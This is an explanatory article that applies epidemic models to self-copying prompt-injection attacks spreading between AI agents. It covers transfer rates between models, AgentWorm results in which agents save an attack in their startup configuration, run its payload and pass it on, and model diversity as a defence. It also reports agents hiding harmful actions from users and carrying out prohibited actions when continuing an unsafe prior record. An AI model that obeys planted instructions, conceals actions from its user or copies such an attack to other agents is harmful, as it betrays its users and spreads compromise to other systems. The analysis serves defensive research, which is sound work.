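# Attack transfer between AI models and the susceptible fraction in AI contagion

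## Epidemic thresholds and what makes an AI agent susceptible

An AI agent is a language model that reads material, keeps state from one step to the next and acts through tools such as email, a web browser or a command line. Agents increasingly read what other agents have written, so a text that takes over one agent can spread by making that agent send it to others. Such a self-copying attack, or strain, can spread only through agents whose models it works on. How much of a population of agents a single strain could reach therefore depends partly on how well attacks transfer from one model to another. Epidemiologists call the corresponding quantity in disease the susceptible fraction, and they have studied its effects mathematically for nearly a century.

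### The simple epidemic model

The standard model sorts a population into people who are susceptible, infected or recovered, and takes the name SIR from the initials. It goes back to Kermack and McKendrick (1927), in *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*, who wanted to know why epidemics end. The usual explanations were that the disease runs out of people to infect or that the germ grows weaker. Kermack and McKendrick showed that an epidemic can end without either. Write x for the density of susceptible people, y for the infected and z for those whom recovery or death has removed. Their simplest case is then

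dx/dt = −κxy,  dy/dt = κxy − ly,  dz/dt = ly

where κ measures how readily the disease passes between people and l is the rate at which the infected recover or die. The model assumes that everyone starts out equally susceptible, that everyone mixes with everyone else, and that one infection confers complete immunity.

The equation for y has a threshold at x = l/κ. The number of infected people grows while x is above it and shrinks once x is below it. An epidemic reduces the number of susceptible people, x, until it falls to l/κ. After that, an infected person is more likely to recover or die than to infect somebody else, and the epidemic dies out with part of the population never infected. If x starts at or below l/κ, there is no epidemic. Kermack and McKendrick also noticed that in a population near the threshold, a slight rise in infectivity can set off a large epidemic "from very little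 apparent cause". They fitted their curve to weekly plague deaths in Bombay in 1905–06 and got a rough match, but warned against reading anything into the fitted constants, since plague in rats met none of the assumptions strictly.

Later epidemiologists express the threshold as a count, the reproduction number R0: the average number of others that one infected individual infects in a clean population. In the model above it equals κN/l, where N is the initial density. *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)* lists its usual ingredients as the contact rate, the likelihood of infection per contact and the time a person stays contagious. For agents it is convenient to merge the rate and the time into contacts per infection, c, the number of other agents that an infected agent reaches before somebody cleans it. If p is the infection probability, the chance that one contact turns a clean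 agent into one that passes the attack on, then

R0 = c × p.

Suppose an infected agent reaches 10 others and p is 0.3. R0 is then 3, so one infection leads on average to 3 new infections, then 9, then 27, and 243 in the fifth generation. If better defences lower p to 0.05, R0 falls to 0.5. Even 100 initial infections then lead to about 50 new ones, then 25, and about 100 new infections in total before the strain dies out.

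An R0 above 1 makes a large outbreak possible but not certain. *AgentWorm* (2026), which applies epidemic equations to AI agents, states that any value above 1 guarantees a self-sustaining outbreak. That holds for equations that leave out chance, but in practice a single infected agent may infect nobody. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, treat every contact as an independent trial. If each message has c readers and each reader is infected with probability p, the chance q that the strain dies out is the smallest solution of q = (1 − p + pq)^c. They take p = 0.107, the rate at which the most resistant model in a benchmark called LivePI followed planted instructions. With ten readers per message, R0 is 1.07 and one infected agent has a 14% chance of starting a lasting outbreak. With twenty readers, the chance is 85%. Real values of p should be lower, because an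 agent that follows a planted instruction does not always pass it on. R0 is also an average, and the number of agents that each infected agent infects can vary widely. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), which measures a reproduction number among AI agents, 43% of the agents infected in the first thirty time steps infected no one.

Contacts are harder to count in practice than in the formula. On a forum where every agent reads every post, as in one simulated stock market that Wang and Saxena examined, c grows with the population. Agents may also have contacts that nobody planned. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) started two supposedly separate test environments with the default settings of mini-SWE-agent, a tool for running coding agents. They found that one environment could read fresh data from the other over a shared network. The researchers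 supplied the address themselves, so the test doesn't show that an agent would find this path on its own.

### Herd immunity and reinfection

R0 assumes that the strain can infect every agent it reaches. If it can infect only a fraction s, the average number of new infections falls to R = R0 × s. The outbreak cannot grow once R0 × s is 1 or less, that is, once s is at most 1/R0. The immune share therefore has to be at least

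1 − 1/R0,

the herd-immunity threshold. For R0 = 3 it is two thirds, and the remaining third is then safe from a large outbreak although each of its members is still open to infection. The formula assumes even mixing, as *Determining Herd Immunity Thresholds for Hepatitis A Virus Transmission* notes before correcting it for imperfect vaccines: divide the threshold by the vaccine's efficacy. The correction matters for software defences too. If a defence fully protects 80% of the agents that install it and does nothing for the rest, a strain with R0 = 3 calls for 83% of agents to install it. At R0 = 6 the required coverage comes out above 100%, so this defence alone cannot stop the strain.

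In the reinfection model, called SIS, a cleaned individual goes straight back to being susceptible. Let i be the infected share, β the rate at which one infected agent infects others in a clean population, and γ the rate at which operators clean infected agents. Then

di/dt = βi(1 − i) − γi.

The infected share stops changing when β(1 − i) = γ, which gives i = 1 − γ/β. Since an infection lasts 1/γ on average, R0 is β/γ, and this share equals 1 − 1/R0. The herd-immunity threshold has the same formula, but here it gives the share of the population that stays infected as long as nothing else changes.

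| R0 | Immune share needed to prevent growth | Lasting infected share with reinfection | Share ever infected if recovery gives immunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | close to 0% |
| 1.1 | 9% | 9% | 18% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 3 | 67% | 67% | 94% |
| 5 | 80% | 80% | 99% |

The last column shows the final size f of an epidemic, calculated from Kermack and McKendrick's equation −ln(1 − f) = R0 × f.

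It is easy to miscalculate R0 by counting contacts over the wrong period. *AgentWorm* assumes that each infected agent contacts five others per cycle and that operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle. For Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model in its tests, the attack success rate was 40%, and the paper gives R0 as 5 × 0.40 = 2.00. At that value, the table gives half the agents staying infected, but the paper projects about 95%. The figure of 2.00 counts only one cycle's contacts, whereas an agent with a 5% chance of being cleaned each cycle stays infected for about twenty cycles on average. The ratio β/γ accounts for this and is about 21. The same formulas imply that about 37% of agents would stay infected even if operators cleaned half of the infected agents every cycle.

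### Code Red and the machines it could infect

Computer security researchers began using epidemic models in the early 1990s to study viruses. Kephart and White (1993), in *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence*, compared such models with records of incidents in a large, stable population of PCs. Few known viruses had ever appeared in a real incident. They attributed this partly to many viruses being below the epidemic threshold, meaning that the viruses worked but did not spread well enough to persist.

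The Code Red worm was far above the epidemic threshold. *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and claffy, 2002) reports that the worm's second version infected more than 359,000 computers in less than fourteen hours on 19 July 2001. The worm tried random internet addresses, roughly eleven a second, and got in through a flaw in IIS, Microsoft's web server program. Only computers running unpatched IIS were susceptible. Some routers and printers crashed when they received the worm's request, but the worm did not infect them.

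Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described the outbreak with a single equation, da/dt = Ka(1 − a), where a is the infected share of the vulnerable servers and K is the number of servers that one infected server could find and infect per hour at the start. This is the reinfection model with the cleaning rate set to zero. Computers that the worm could not infect affect the equation only by lowering K, because each copy has to search longer when fewer of the random addresses belong to vulnerable machines. Fitting the equation to the data gave K = 1.8. When the worm became active again on 1 August, K was about 0.7. The code had not changed, so Staniford and colleagues concluded that the number of vulnerable servers had fallen to a little under 40% of its earlier level.

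Direct counts show a smaller fall. Moore and colleagues counted about 275,000 infected addresses on the first day of the August outbreak, compared with 359,000 in July, and they too attributed the difference mainly to patching. The two counts are not directly comparable, because the July outbreak was still growing when the worm's built-in timer stopped it. Both sets of figures show a fall, but neither establishes how many owners had patched.

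Code Red also shows the difference between the two epidemic models. The worm was stored only in memory, so a reboot removed it, but the machine could be infected again as soon as it came back online, as in SIS. Some machines were infected while their owners were installing the patch. Once installed, the patch permanently removed a machine from the susceptible population, as recovery does in SIR.

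This suggests using varied software as a defence. Staniford and colleagues pointed out that a worm spreads faster the more common the vulnerable program is, and expected worm writers to look for services that were both widespread and uniform. They estimated that a new IIS flaw would have exposed about 26% of some 12.6 million web servers. If the owners of those servers had split them evenly among four unrelated programs, a worm built for one flaw would have had a quarter as many targets, and K would have been a quarter as large. Software engineers already had a related idea, N-version programming, in which several independently written versions of a program run side by side and vote, so that a fault in one does not decide the result. Wang and Saxena suggest the same for AI agents, provided that different models fail independently under attack.

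### Three kinds of attack, and what makes one contagious

Attacks on language models come in three main kinds. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse, such as a request for help with a crime. An adversarial input is one that an attacker has altered, often using a computer search, so that the model makes a mistake. The alteration may be a change to an image too slight for a person to notice. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material that a model reads, which the model then follows as if its user had given them. These kinds overlap. For example, an attacker can use a computer search to find a string of characters that works as a jailbreak, then hide it in a web page for an agent to read.

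None of these is contagious by itself. Wang and Saxena note that in July 2025 readers found 18 research manuscripts with hidden instructions asking AI reviewers for a favourable report. This was prompt injection, but it would not have spread, because a model that obeyed would only have written the review it asked for. To spread, an attack must also make the agent write a working copy of it where another agent will read it, and that agent must obey it too. Wu and colleagues make the same distinction between exposure and adoption: a message has no effect until the recipient acts on it, and the chain continues only if the recipient passes it on. Researchers have built attacks that do all of this in email assistants and other systems.

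### A model yields with some probability

A machine's owner could check whether it was susceptible to Code Red, but an AI agent's susceptibility is a probability, and an attack that fails against a model in one setting can succeed against the same model in another. To measure how large the difference can be, Wu and colleagues built 20 scenarios in which an agent with working tools could carry out a prohibited action, and ran each in several forms. On normal tasks, the agents did harm in 0–5% of cases, depending on the model. When they were given the record of a task in which a previous agent had already started on the prohibited course, and were told to continue, they did harm in 40–95% of cases. Direct requests for the same harm, with the same tools and target, led to harm less often than these records did, by 5 to 45 percentage points. With 20 scenarios, a 5-point gap is a single scenario,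 so the low end of that range means little, but the contrast with normal tasks is too large to dismiss in this way. The researchers made the unsafe records with a modified model and inserted them by hand, so it remains unclear how persuasive the messages that agents naturally send each other would be.

Repeated attempts also raise the reproduction number. *Overcoming COVID-19 in China despite shortcomings of the public health system* gives this number for a person who meets m others n times each as m × (1 − (1 − p)^n), where p is the chance of infection per meeting. In the earlier example of a strain that was dying out, p was 0.05 and ten agents were within reach. If each agent reads the message once, R0 is 0.5. If each reads it ten times, the chance of infection rises to about 40% and R0 to about 4. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so it overestimates R0 if a model that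 has refused a text tends to refuse it again.

Agents have no full equivalent of the IIS patch either. An agent worm exploits the ability to follow instructions, which is what makes agents useful, so defences lower p without bringing it to zero, as Wang and Saxena argue. Wu and colleagues likewise do not assume that an agent is immune once it has returned to safe behaviour. Both points favour the reinfection model over SIR for agents, at least until developers change the AI model or its safeguards.

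Graded susceptibility also changes how far an outbreak spreads, even when R0 is the same. Suppose again that each infected agent reaches ten others. In one population, 30% of agents always catch the strain and the other 70% never do, much as with Code Red. In another, every agent catches it with probability 0.3 at each contact. In both, an infected agent initially infects three others on average. If agents can be reinfected, the strain settles at 20% of the first population, because 70% can never catch it, and at 67% of the second, where an agent that resists one message may still be infected by the next.

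## From an attack's success rate to the chance of infection

Most studies of attacks on language models report how often an attack succeeds against one model, not the infection probability, p, needed to calculate a reproduction number. Some also report how "transferable" the attack is to other models, but researchers use that word for at least three different measurements.

### Three measurements called transferability

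Suppose researchers try 100 attacks on two models, A and B. Of these attacks, 40 work on A, 30 work on B, and 24 work on both.

The simplest measure is the attack success rate on the new model, here 30%, regardless of whether the attacks worked on the model they were built for. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) uses this measure. It takes the fake images that a detector originally recognised and reports the share that the detector accepts as genuine after an attacker has altered them using another detector. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) likewise defines a jailbreak's transferability as the ability of a prompt optimised for one model to draw harmful behaviour from another.

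The transfer rate counts only the attacks that worked on the source model, so from A to B it is 24 out of 40, or 60%. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024) define it as this conditional probability for image classifiers in *LOTOS*. They decided against the share of all attacks that fool both models, which is 24% in the example, because that share also depends on how good the attack method is. If a weaker method produced only 20 attacks that worked on A, and 12 of those worked on B, the share that fooled both would halve to 12%, but the transfer rate would still be 60%.

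Other studies measure how many models a single attack breaks, which could be called its breadth. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions in material that 13 models were reading. The largest group of near-identical successful attacks contained 63 attacks, which between them worked on nine models. Breadth resembles the susceptible fraction, but it counts models rather than agents, so a strain that works on only two models out of ten could infect most agents if most agents run on those two.

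For an epidemic, the transfer rate is the most useful of the three, because a circulating strain has already worked on the agent sending it. Attacks that fail everywhere never circulate, but they lower an ordinary success rate. In the competition, 8.5% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded. When the organisers reran 2,679 attacks that had each succeeded against some model, 45% succeeded against Gemini. For Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, the figures were 0.5% and 2.5%. The transfer rate also depends on which model the attack first worked on. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded far more often on other models than attacks that had worked on other models did on Opus.

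A transfer rate is an average over many attacks, but an outbreak involves one strain. A rate of 60% could mean that every attack works on model B in 60% of attempts, or that 60% of the attacks always work on it and the rest never do. Suppose that all agents run B and that each infected agent reaches two others. In the first case, every strain has an R0 of 1.2. In the second, 60% of strains have an R0 of 2 and the rest cannot spread.

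### What counts as a success

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same attack can succeed once and fail the next time. If a jailbreak works in 10% of responses, a researcher who collects ten responses and counts the jailbreak as successful if any of them works will record a success 65% of the time. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) collected ten responses from each of 20 open-weight models to each of 10,329 jailbreak prompts and had another model score the responses. They call the average score a jailbreak's strength and the highest score its success. The average is the better guide to the chance of infection for an agent that reads a message once.

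The choice of measure can also make two similar models look different. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 small models to refuse harmful requests and collected 20 responses from each model to each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. They called a jailbreak reliable if it worked at least nine times in ten. The table shows how often a reliable jailbreak on one model was also reliable on another, and how the second model did on the tenth of prompts that worked best on the first.

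| What the two models share | Reliable jailbreaks that stay reliable | Average success on the second model, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model, with safety training in a different order | 75.0% | 99.4% |
| Only the pretraining data | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Neither | 58.7% | 91.9% |

All the models had the same kind of safety training. Models built on the same pretrained model were almost interchangeable on average, yet a quarter of the reliable jailbreaks succeeded less than nine times in ten when moved between them. A transfer rate with a strict cut-off can therefore suggest a barrier that would hardly slow an outbreak. The study's automatic judge also missed many refusals, and an audit of its labels lowered the average success rate from 53% to 28%.

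It helps to compare an attack's success rate on another model with its success rate when researchers repeat it on its source model. In the competition, attacks often failed when repeated. About half or more of the attacks that had already worked on the Claude and GPT models worked on them again. If an attack succeeds only half the time on its source model, a 45% success rate on another model is a small drop.

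Judges also add noise. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, tested four ways of generating jailbreaks and ran the judge ten times. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row lowered the measured success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict. The drop disappeared when the researchers turned off the judge's randomness, so it came from the judge, not the models under attack. Some of these comparisons used only ten requests, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

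### From exposure to onward copying

An accurate success rate on the right model would still not be an infection probability. A contact leads to a new infection only if four things happen:

- **Exposure:** the agent's model reads the strain. A filter may remove it first, or the agent may never open the message.
- **Adoption:** the agent follows the instructions.
- **Persistence:** the instructions remain in force until the agent next has a chance to pass them on, for example because the agent has saved them.
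- **Onward copying:** the agent puts a working copy where another agent will read it.

The infection probability is the product of these chances, each taken on the condition that the previous step has happened:

p = P(exposure) × P(adoption) × P(persistence) × P(copying).

If the four chances are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, p is about 0.17, and a strain that reaches ten agents has an R0 of about 1.7. Using the adoption rate of 0.6 as p would give an R0 of 6.

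Jailbreak tests usually measure only adoption, because the researcher enters the text directly and so guarantees exposure. Their results are therefore often too high to use as p, but they can also be too low. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid this from its user. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts but met the other requirements in only about half of those, which gives the attack success rate of 8.5%. But a strain can also spread through an agent that openly reports what it has done, at least until somebody reads the report.

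### AgentWorm: infection measured in phases

*AgentWorm* comes closer to measuring p because it tests a complete self-copying attack. It targets OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal AI agents, which has more than 40,000 active installations. The attack is designed to make an agent save it among the instructions the agent loads at every start. The saved text instructs the agent to carry out a harmful task (the payload) and to include the attack in its messages to other agents.

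The researchers combined three routes of infection (a web page, an add-on package and a direct message) with three payloads: gathering information about the computer, wasting its resources, and fetching further orders from the attacker. They ran each of the nine combinations 50 times on each of five models, for 2,250 trials in all. An infected agent had up to three attempts per trial, each lasting up to eight turns of conversation. No one intervened after the start, and they reset the test system before every trial.

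They checked the result directly. A trial passed the persistence phase if the attack appeared in the agent's configuration file, and the execution phase if the payload left its marker on the computer after a restart. To test propagation, the researchers sent the agent a routine message in a new channel and looked for the attack in its reply. The noise of an AI judge therefore plays no part in these figures. Overall success required all three phases, and ranged from 0.40 to 0.84 depending on the model. The results for the four models that the researchers tested first were:

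| Model | Persistence | Propagation | Execution | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| GLM-5 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

In terms of the four steps above, exposure was certain, the persistence phase covers both adoption and saving, and the propagation phase covers onward copying. The attack can spread without execution. Kimi-K2.5 agents often saved the attack and then blocked its payload at the next restart, but many of them still passed the attack on. The paper calls these agents asymptomatic carriers. Subtracting the last column from the propagation column shows that they made up about 15% of all Kimi trials, or more than a quarter of the Kimi agents that spread the attack. An epidemic calculation should therefore use a rate of 0.55 for Kimi rather than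 0.40.

The same difference matters for defence. Restricting what an agent could execute suppressed the payload, but the attack could still copy itself. A security team that watched only for harmful commands would have concluded that the defence worked. OpenClaw's sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, stopped the spread because it prevented the agent from saving the attack. None of the public configurations the researchers found had the sandbox switched on.

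In a separate test, the saved attack was still in place after five restarts in all 90 trials. How long an infection lasts, and so how many other agents it reaches, depends on when a person or a security tool removes it.

An average over nine combinations also hides large differences. Attacks on GLM-5 succeeded 90% of the time when they arrived through add-on packages, but only 39% of the time when they used either of the other routes. Each strain uses a particular route, so GLM-5's overall rate of 56% does not describe any strain that could circulate. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes measuring this variation by subtracting the average success rate from the best one and dividing by the best. The result is 0 if all variants of an attack do equally well and approaches 1 if only one of them works. For the nine combinations in AgentWorm, it is 0.14 for MiniMax-M2.5,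 0.39 for GLM-5 and 0.46 for Kimi-K2.5.

The route that infects an agent most readily may not spread the attack furthest. Against MiniMax-M2.5, direct messages had the highest success rate, at 96%. But when the attack passed along chains of up to five agents, direct messages succeeded at only 74% of steps, compared with 86% for web pages and 96% for add-on packages. Web pages and packages deliver the same text every time, whereas each agent wrote the direct message out again, and the text became vaguer and less commanding along the chain.

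*AgentWorm* also reports comparable infection rates on Hermes Agent, a separately developed program, in a "transferability" experiment that used an adapted version of the attack. The result shows that the attack's design works on another program, but not that a strain circulating among OpenClaw agents could infect Hermes agents without being adapted.

### Chance or lasting resistance

An attack may fail against an agent by chance, or because the agent resists that attack every time. These cases lead to different outbreaks, and AgentWorm's repeated attempts offer a way to tell them apart.

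If each attempt had the same independent probability a of success, an attack would succeed within three attempts with probability 1 − (1 − a)³. The first-attempt success rate was 0.22 for Kimi-K2.5 and 0.48 for GLM-5, which would give three-attempt rates of 0.53 and 0.86. The measured rates were lower, at 0.40 and 0.56, which suggests lasting resistance in both models.

The formula assumes that every failure leads to another attempt, but in AgentWorm only a failure to save the attack did. If an agent saved the attack but did not execute or spread it, the trial ended and counted as a failure. The formula should therefore apply only to saving the attack (the persistence phase). Of the Kimi agents that saved the attack, 0.40/0.65, or 62%, completed all phases. If this share is the same at every attempt, the chance of saving the attack at the first attempt was 0.22/0.62, or about 0.36. Three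 independent attempts raise that chance to 0.73, and the chance of completing all phases is 62% of this, or 0.45.

| Model | First attempt | Predicted if every failure leads to a retry | Predicted if only failed saving does | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| GLM-5 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

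With this correction, chance explains most of the results for three of the four models. Their remaining gaps of one to five points are not much larger than the sampling error with 450 trials per model. GLM-5 still falls 23 points short of the prediction.

GLM-5 also has the sharpest contrast between routes, and combining unlike conditions can produce such a gap by itself. Suppose half of the trials use an attack that always works at once and the other half use one that never works. The success rate is 50% on the first attempt and still 50% after three, although no agent has become more resistant. If attempts were independent within each combination, GLM-5's nine published success rates would imply a first-attempt rate of between 0.29 and 0.44, depending on which combinations the failures after saving belonged to. The actual rate was 0.48. Differences between the combinations therefore explain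 part of the gap, and perhaps most of it. The rest may come from weaker wording in later attempts, or from traces of the earlier attempt in the agent's files, since the researchers reset the system only between trials.

Resistance that depends on the route gives limited protection. GLM-5 may refuse a direct message every time and still install an infected package.

Studies of ordinary jailbreaks find the same mixture of chance and resistance. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each harmful request its own chance of success and describes the spread of these chances with a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. After a large number of attempts N, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), where α is small if many requests have almost no chance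 of success. If all requests had the same chance, the share would shrink much faster, at an exponential rate. Using 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler baseline. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that real results follow a clean power law, but agrees that averaging over unequal chances can produce such slow gains.

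A single success rate can therefore be misleading about repeated exposure. In one test by Feng and colleagues, one of two attacks was less successful at the first attempt but more successful by the fifteenth.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that successes came early. With TAP, a method that rewrites a failed jailbreak step by step, 247 of the 477 successes against Fable 5 came at the first step, and later steps soon added few more. The study describes the refusals that remained as stable. If each step had a constant chance of about one half of succeeding, successes would also come early, but few requests would still be refused by the end.

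Repeated attempts may also not be independent. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a test that sent the same text a hundred times to a model with its randomness switched off, so the responses hardly varied. Under such settings, an agent that reads the same message ten times has about the same chance of infection as one that reads it once.

### The projection for 40,000 agents

*AgentWorm* uses its success rates to project an outbreak among all 40,000 OpenClaw agents. The contact and cleaning rates given earlier, k = 5 agents and γ = 5% per cycle, are assumptions and not measurements. Early in an outbreak, each infected agent adds k × ASR new infections per cycle, where ASR is the overall attack success rate, so the number of infected agents is multiplied by 1 + k × ASR before cleaning. Logarithms turn this growth and the cleaning into continuous rates, and their ratio is the reproduction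 number:

R0 = ln(1 + k × ASR) / −ln(1 − γ).

For Kimi-K2.5 this is ln 3 / 0.051, or about 21, as mentioned earlier. For MiniMax-M2.5 it is ln 5.2 / 0.051, or about 32. At MiniMax's rate, the outbreak nears its final level within seven or eight cycles.

With these contact and cleaning rates, the outbreak grows for any success rate above about 1%, so errors of a few points in the measured success rates hardly matter. The cleaning rate matters more. To stop growth, operators would have to clean two thirds of infected agents per cycle at Kimi's success rate and about 81% at MiniMax's. An earlier version of the paper assumed no cleaning and projected that every agent would eventually be infected.

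Another weakness is that the attack always reached its target in the tests, and the target had little else to read. The researchers expect slower spread in practice, because busy channels would make the attack less prominent, people might notice odd requests, and some owners restrict what their agents may do. They do not estimate the size of these effects.

The high values of R0 also require infected agents to keep meeting new agents. An infected agent makes about a hundred contacts in its roughly twenty cycles. If these are always with the same five agents, it can infect at most five, however long it stays infected. R0 then depends heavily on whether failures are due to chance. If the success rate is 0.40 and attempts are independent, twenty cycles are enough to infect practically all five, and R0 is close to 5. If instead 60% of agents resist every attempt, R0 is 2.

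Lasting resistance would lower the projection even if contacts were always new. If the attack's success rate of 0.40 against Kimi meant that it always works on 40% of agents and never works on the other 60%, the same contact and cleaning rates would leave about 38% infected in the long run, compared with the paper's 95%. The retry results for Kimi fit chance better than lasting resistance, but three attempts within one trial are weak evidence of what would happen over twenty cycles.

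Finally, each projection applies a single success rate to all 40,000 agents, as if they all ran the same model. OpenClaw's owners choose among many models, so a strain that spreads easily between MiniMax agents may next reach an agent running Kimi or GLM-5.

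## The threshold when agents run different models

The formula R0 = c × p uses one infection probability for the whole population. If some agents run MiniMax-M2.5 and others run Kimi-K2.5, there are four probabilities, because agents running either model can pass the strain to agents running the same model or the other one. A plain average of the four can mislead, because the right weights depend on which agents are currently infected, which changes as the strain spreads. Epidemiologists handle the same problem in diseases that infect several species with a table of averages called the next-generation matrix.

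### Building the matrix

Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Metz (1990), in *On the definition and the computation of the basic reproduction ratio R0*, worked out the mathematics for any population whose members differ in how easily they catch a disease or pass it on. For AI agents, let sⱼ be the share of the population that runs model j. An infected agent reaches c others before somebody cleans it, and if it meets agents at random, c × sⱼ of these run model j. Each of them becomes infected with probability pᵢⱼ, where i is the model of the agent that sends the strain. The entry for source model i and target model j is therefore

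Kᵢⱼ = c × sⱼ × pᵢⱼ,

the average number of agents running model j that one infected agent running model i infects in a clean population.

As an illustrative calculation, suppose that half of all agents run model A, half run model B, and c is 10. An infected agent then meets five agents of each model. Let the infection probability be 0.16 from A to A, 0.12 from B to B, and 0.10 in either direction between them. The matrix is:

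| One infected agent running | infects, among A agents | infects, among B agents |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Each infected A agent infects on average 0.8 A agents and 0.5 B agents, and each infected B agent infects 0.5 A agents and 0.6 B agents. An outbreak that starts with one A agent therefore averages 1.30 new infections in the first generation, 1.59 in the second and 1.93 in the third. The total grows by a factor of 1.30, then 1.22, and then 1.21 in every later generation. An outbreak that starts with a B agent grows more slowly at first but settles at the same factor. This factor is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, and Diekmann and colleagues define R0 as this number. The usual threshold still applies with this definition, so the strain can invade a clean population if R0 is above 1 and cannot if it is below 1.

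For two models there is an explicit formula. If u and v are the numbers that agents infect within their own model, and x and y are the numbers they infect in the other, then

R0 = ½ [u + v + √((u − v)² + 4xy)].

Here that is ½ [1.4 + √1.04], or 1.21. In either half of this population alone, the strain would die out, since 0.8 and 0.6 are both below 1. It persists only because the two halves keep reinfecting each other. *Who acquires infection from whom and how?*, a review of diseases with several host species, calls a species a "maintenance host" only if it could sustain the disease without the others. Neither model in the example is a maintenance host, so testing each model separately would not reveal that the strain can persist in the mixed population.

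The cross terms enter the formula only as a product, so transfer has to work in both directions to raise R0. Suppose each A agent infects 0.9 B agents, while each B agent infects 0.1 A agents. The two numbers still add up to 1, but R0 falls from 1.21 to 1.02. If B agents never infect A agents, R0 is 0.8. The strain still reaches B agents, but every chain of infections eventually ends. Lopsided transfer is realistic for language models, as the results for Claude Opus 4.5 in the prompt-injection competition showed.

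Diekmann and colleagues use an extreme case to explain why R0 cannot be the largest number of infections that any one type causes. Some diseases pass only from insect to host and from host to insect. If each insect infects eight hosts and each host infects 0.1 insects, the number infected rises eightfold in one generation and falls to a tenth in the next. Over two generations it is multiplied by 0.8, so R0 is √0.8, about 0.89, and the disease dies out.

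Papers differ in whether they give each source of infection a row or a column of the matrix. *The basic reproduction number, R0, in structured populations* (2019) uses rows, as above, while *The construction of next-generation matrices for compartmental epidemic models* (Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Roberts, 2010) uses columns. R0 is the same either way, but a reader who confuses the two layouts will get the direction of transfer wrong.

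Wu and colleagues wrote this matrix for agents from different model families. Their version also lets the contact and recovery rates vary by model, so if one model's infected agents go unnoticed for longer, each of them infects more agents of every model. They had not measured either rate and could not calculate R0 for any real system.

### Equally used models

The matrix needs a probability for every pair of models, which is 100 numbers for ten models. A simpler case shows how diversity affects the threshold. Suppose that m models are equally common, that the infection probability is a between agents of the same model, and that it is t between agents of different models. Each model has a share of 1/m. An infected agent then infects ca/m agents of its own model and ct/m agents of each of the other m − 1 models. The total is the same whichever model the infected agent runs, so the number of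 infected agents grows by this factor in every generation:

R0 = c(a + (m − 1)t)/m.

Rearranged, this is

R0 = ct + c(a − t)/m.

Only the last term shrinks as the number of models grows. However many models there are, R0 stays above ct, the number of infections that an agent would cause if everybody it met ran a different model. Adding models can therefore stop a strain only if ct is below 1, that is, if

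t < 1/c.

When this condition holds, R0 falls below 1 once m exceeds c(a − t)/(1 − ct). The table uses c = 5, the number of contacts per cycle that *AgentWorm* assumes, and a = 0.84, the success rate it measured against MiniMax-M2.5. The values of t are illustrative.

| t | R0 with 2 models | R0 with 10 models | Limit of R0 with ever more models | Models needed for R0 below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
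| 0 | 2.10 | 0.42 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 2.23 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 2.35 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 8 |
| 0.15 | 2.48 | 1.10 | 0.75 | 14 |
| 0.20 | 2.60 | 1.32 | 1.00 | no number is enough |

The number of models needed rises slowly at first, then very fast as t approaches its critical value of 0.20. It is 34 at t = 0.18 and 66 at t = 0.19. A small error in measuring t near the threshold can therefore change whether a plan to diversify looks practical. The value of a matters much less. Using MiniMax's propagation rate of 0.95 for a raises the last column to 5, 7, 9 and 17 models. The critical value of t stays at 0.20 because it equals 1/c, which does not depend on a.

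The quantity t is an infection probability, not a transfer rate. If 24% of the strains that work on one model also work on another, and work equally well there, t is on average 0.24 × 0.84, or about 0.20. With five contacts per infection, a transfer rate of about a quarter is therefore enough that model diversity no longer stops the spread.

Plant scientists reached the same condition when they asked whether farmers could control disease by sowing several varieties of a crop together. Mikaberidze, McDonald and Bonhoeffer (2014), in *How to develop smarter host mixtures to control plant disease?*, modelled a field with equal amounts of n varieties and n strains of a pathogen. Each strain infects one variety best and all the others at the same lower rate. Adding varieties always reduced disease, but it could eliminate it only if a strain could not survive on the varieties it was poorly suited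 to. Otherwise, disease levelled off above zero as the number of varieties grew.

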